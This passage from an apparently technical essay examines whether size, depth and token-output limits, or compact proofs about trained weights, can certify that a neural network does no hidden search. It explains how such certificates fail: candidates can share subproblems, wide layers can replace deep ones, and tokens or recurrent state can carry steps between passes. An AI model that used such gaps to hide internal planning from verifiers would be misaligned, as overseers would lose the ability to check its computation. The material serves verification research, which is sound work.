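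The heater controller shows how to count the candidates that fit. The cost of setting *a* in situation *s* is |*s* − 2*a*|, which equals ReLU(*s* − 2*a*) + ReLU(2*a* − *s*), so scoring each candidate takes two ReLU units and scoring eight takes 16. The network can then find the lowest cost with a knockout tournament. The lower of two costs *p* and *q* is *p* − ReLU(*p* − *q*), which takes two units, one to carry *p* forward and one for the difference. The tournament has seven comparisons in three rounds, which take 14 units. In total, finding the lowest of eight costs takes 30 units in four hidden layers, not counting those needed to track which setting has that cost.

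For *m* candidates, where *m* is a power of two, this design needs 4*m* − 2 units and 1 + log₂ *m* hidden layers. With 1,022 units and nine hidden layers, it can score 256 candidates. A design that uses fewer units per candidate might score more, but if every candidate needs at least one unit of its own, 1,022 units can't score more than 1,022 candidates.

That limit fails when candidates share parts. Suppose a route passes through ten stages with a choice of three rooms at each, which gives 3^10, or 59,049, possible routes. A network can find the best one by keeping only the best route to each room and extending those three routes to the next stage. This takes nine extensions per move, or 81 over the nine moves. A size limit therefore restricts how many separate scores a network can compute, but not how many plans it can choose among.

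Limiting depth has a similar weakness. A wide network can replace the eight-round tournament for 256 candidates by comparing all 32,640 pairs at once. A depth limit is more restrictive when each step depends on the result of the previous one, but even then a network can sometimes combine steps, as Ma and Sojoudi showed for graph search.

These limits also cannot rule out all search. Choosing the better of two options takes only a few units, so almost any useful network is large enough to do it. The certificate would rule out only large searches of a specified kind, and the limits would make the network less capable.

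### What repeated passes undo

A language model runs once for each token it writes and then reads that token on later passes. If a model with 100 layers writes 10,000 tokens, the longest chain of dependent steps grows from 100 layers to a million. The number of plans the model can score also grows. A model with 10 billion parameters performs roughly 20 billion operations per token. If scoring a plan takes a million operations and the plans share no work, the model can score at most 20,000 plans in one pass and 200 million in 10,000 passes.

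In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate one pass of a transformer with limited numerical precision. They later proved that transformers can solve every problem in P if they can write a polynomial number of intermediate steps.

Depth limits therefore also need a limit on feedback. In a standard transformer, any chain of dependent steps longer than the number of layers must pass through a written token, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. A certifier could limit how many tokens the model writes before answering. But AI agents do long tasks by writing many tokens, so a strict limit would rule out much of what people use them for. Recurrent networks such as the Sokoban agents can carry their full internal state from one pass to the next, so they avoid the 17-bit bottleneck.

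### Proofs about small trained networks

Researchers can also prove facts about the particular weights that training produced, if the network is small enough. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained small transformers to output the largest of several numbers. They used 102 computer-assisted proof strategies to prove lower bounds on accuracy, and tested the strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points.

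The simplest proof runs the network on every input. With four numbers, each taking one of 64 values, that means about 16.8 million inputs. A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works. If the network attends mainly to larger numbers, for instance, the proof can bound the combined influence of the smaller ones instead of checking every combination. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and that more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds.

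These proofs certify accuracy, and a network that searches can be just as accurate as one that doesn't. The task also resembles the last step of a search, since the network selects the highest of several values. But the same method could limit how much a hidden search affects the output. Suppose the part of the network that researchers understand scores the right answer at least 5 points above every other answer, and they can prove that the rest of the network changes any of these gaps by at most 2 points. Then the unexplained part can't change the answer on the inputs the proof covers, whatever it contains.

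Gross and colleagues identify the compounding of small unexplained errors as a key obstacle. If each layer could enlarge an error by 10%, twenty layers would multiply it by 6.7, and the 2-point shift would become more than 13 points. Results on other small networks have also been mixed. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used their explanation of networks trained on an algebra problem to prove accuracy of at least 95% in about a third of the time that checking every input would take, but this worked for 45% of the networks they trained.
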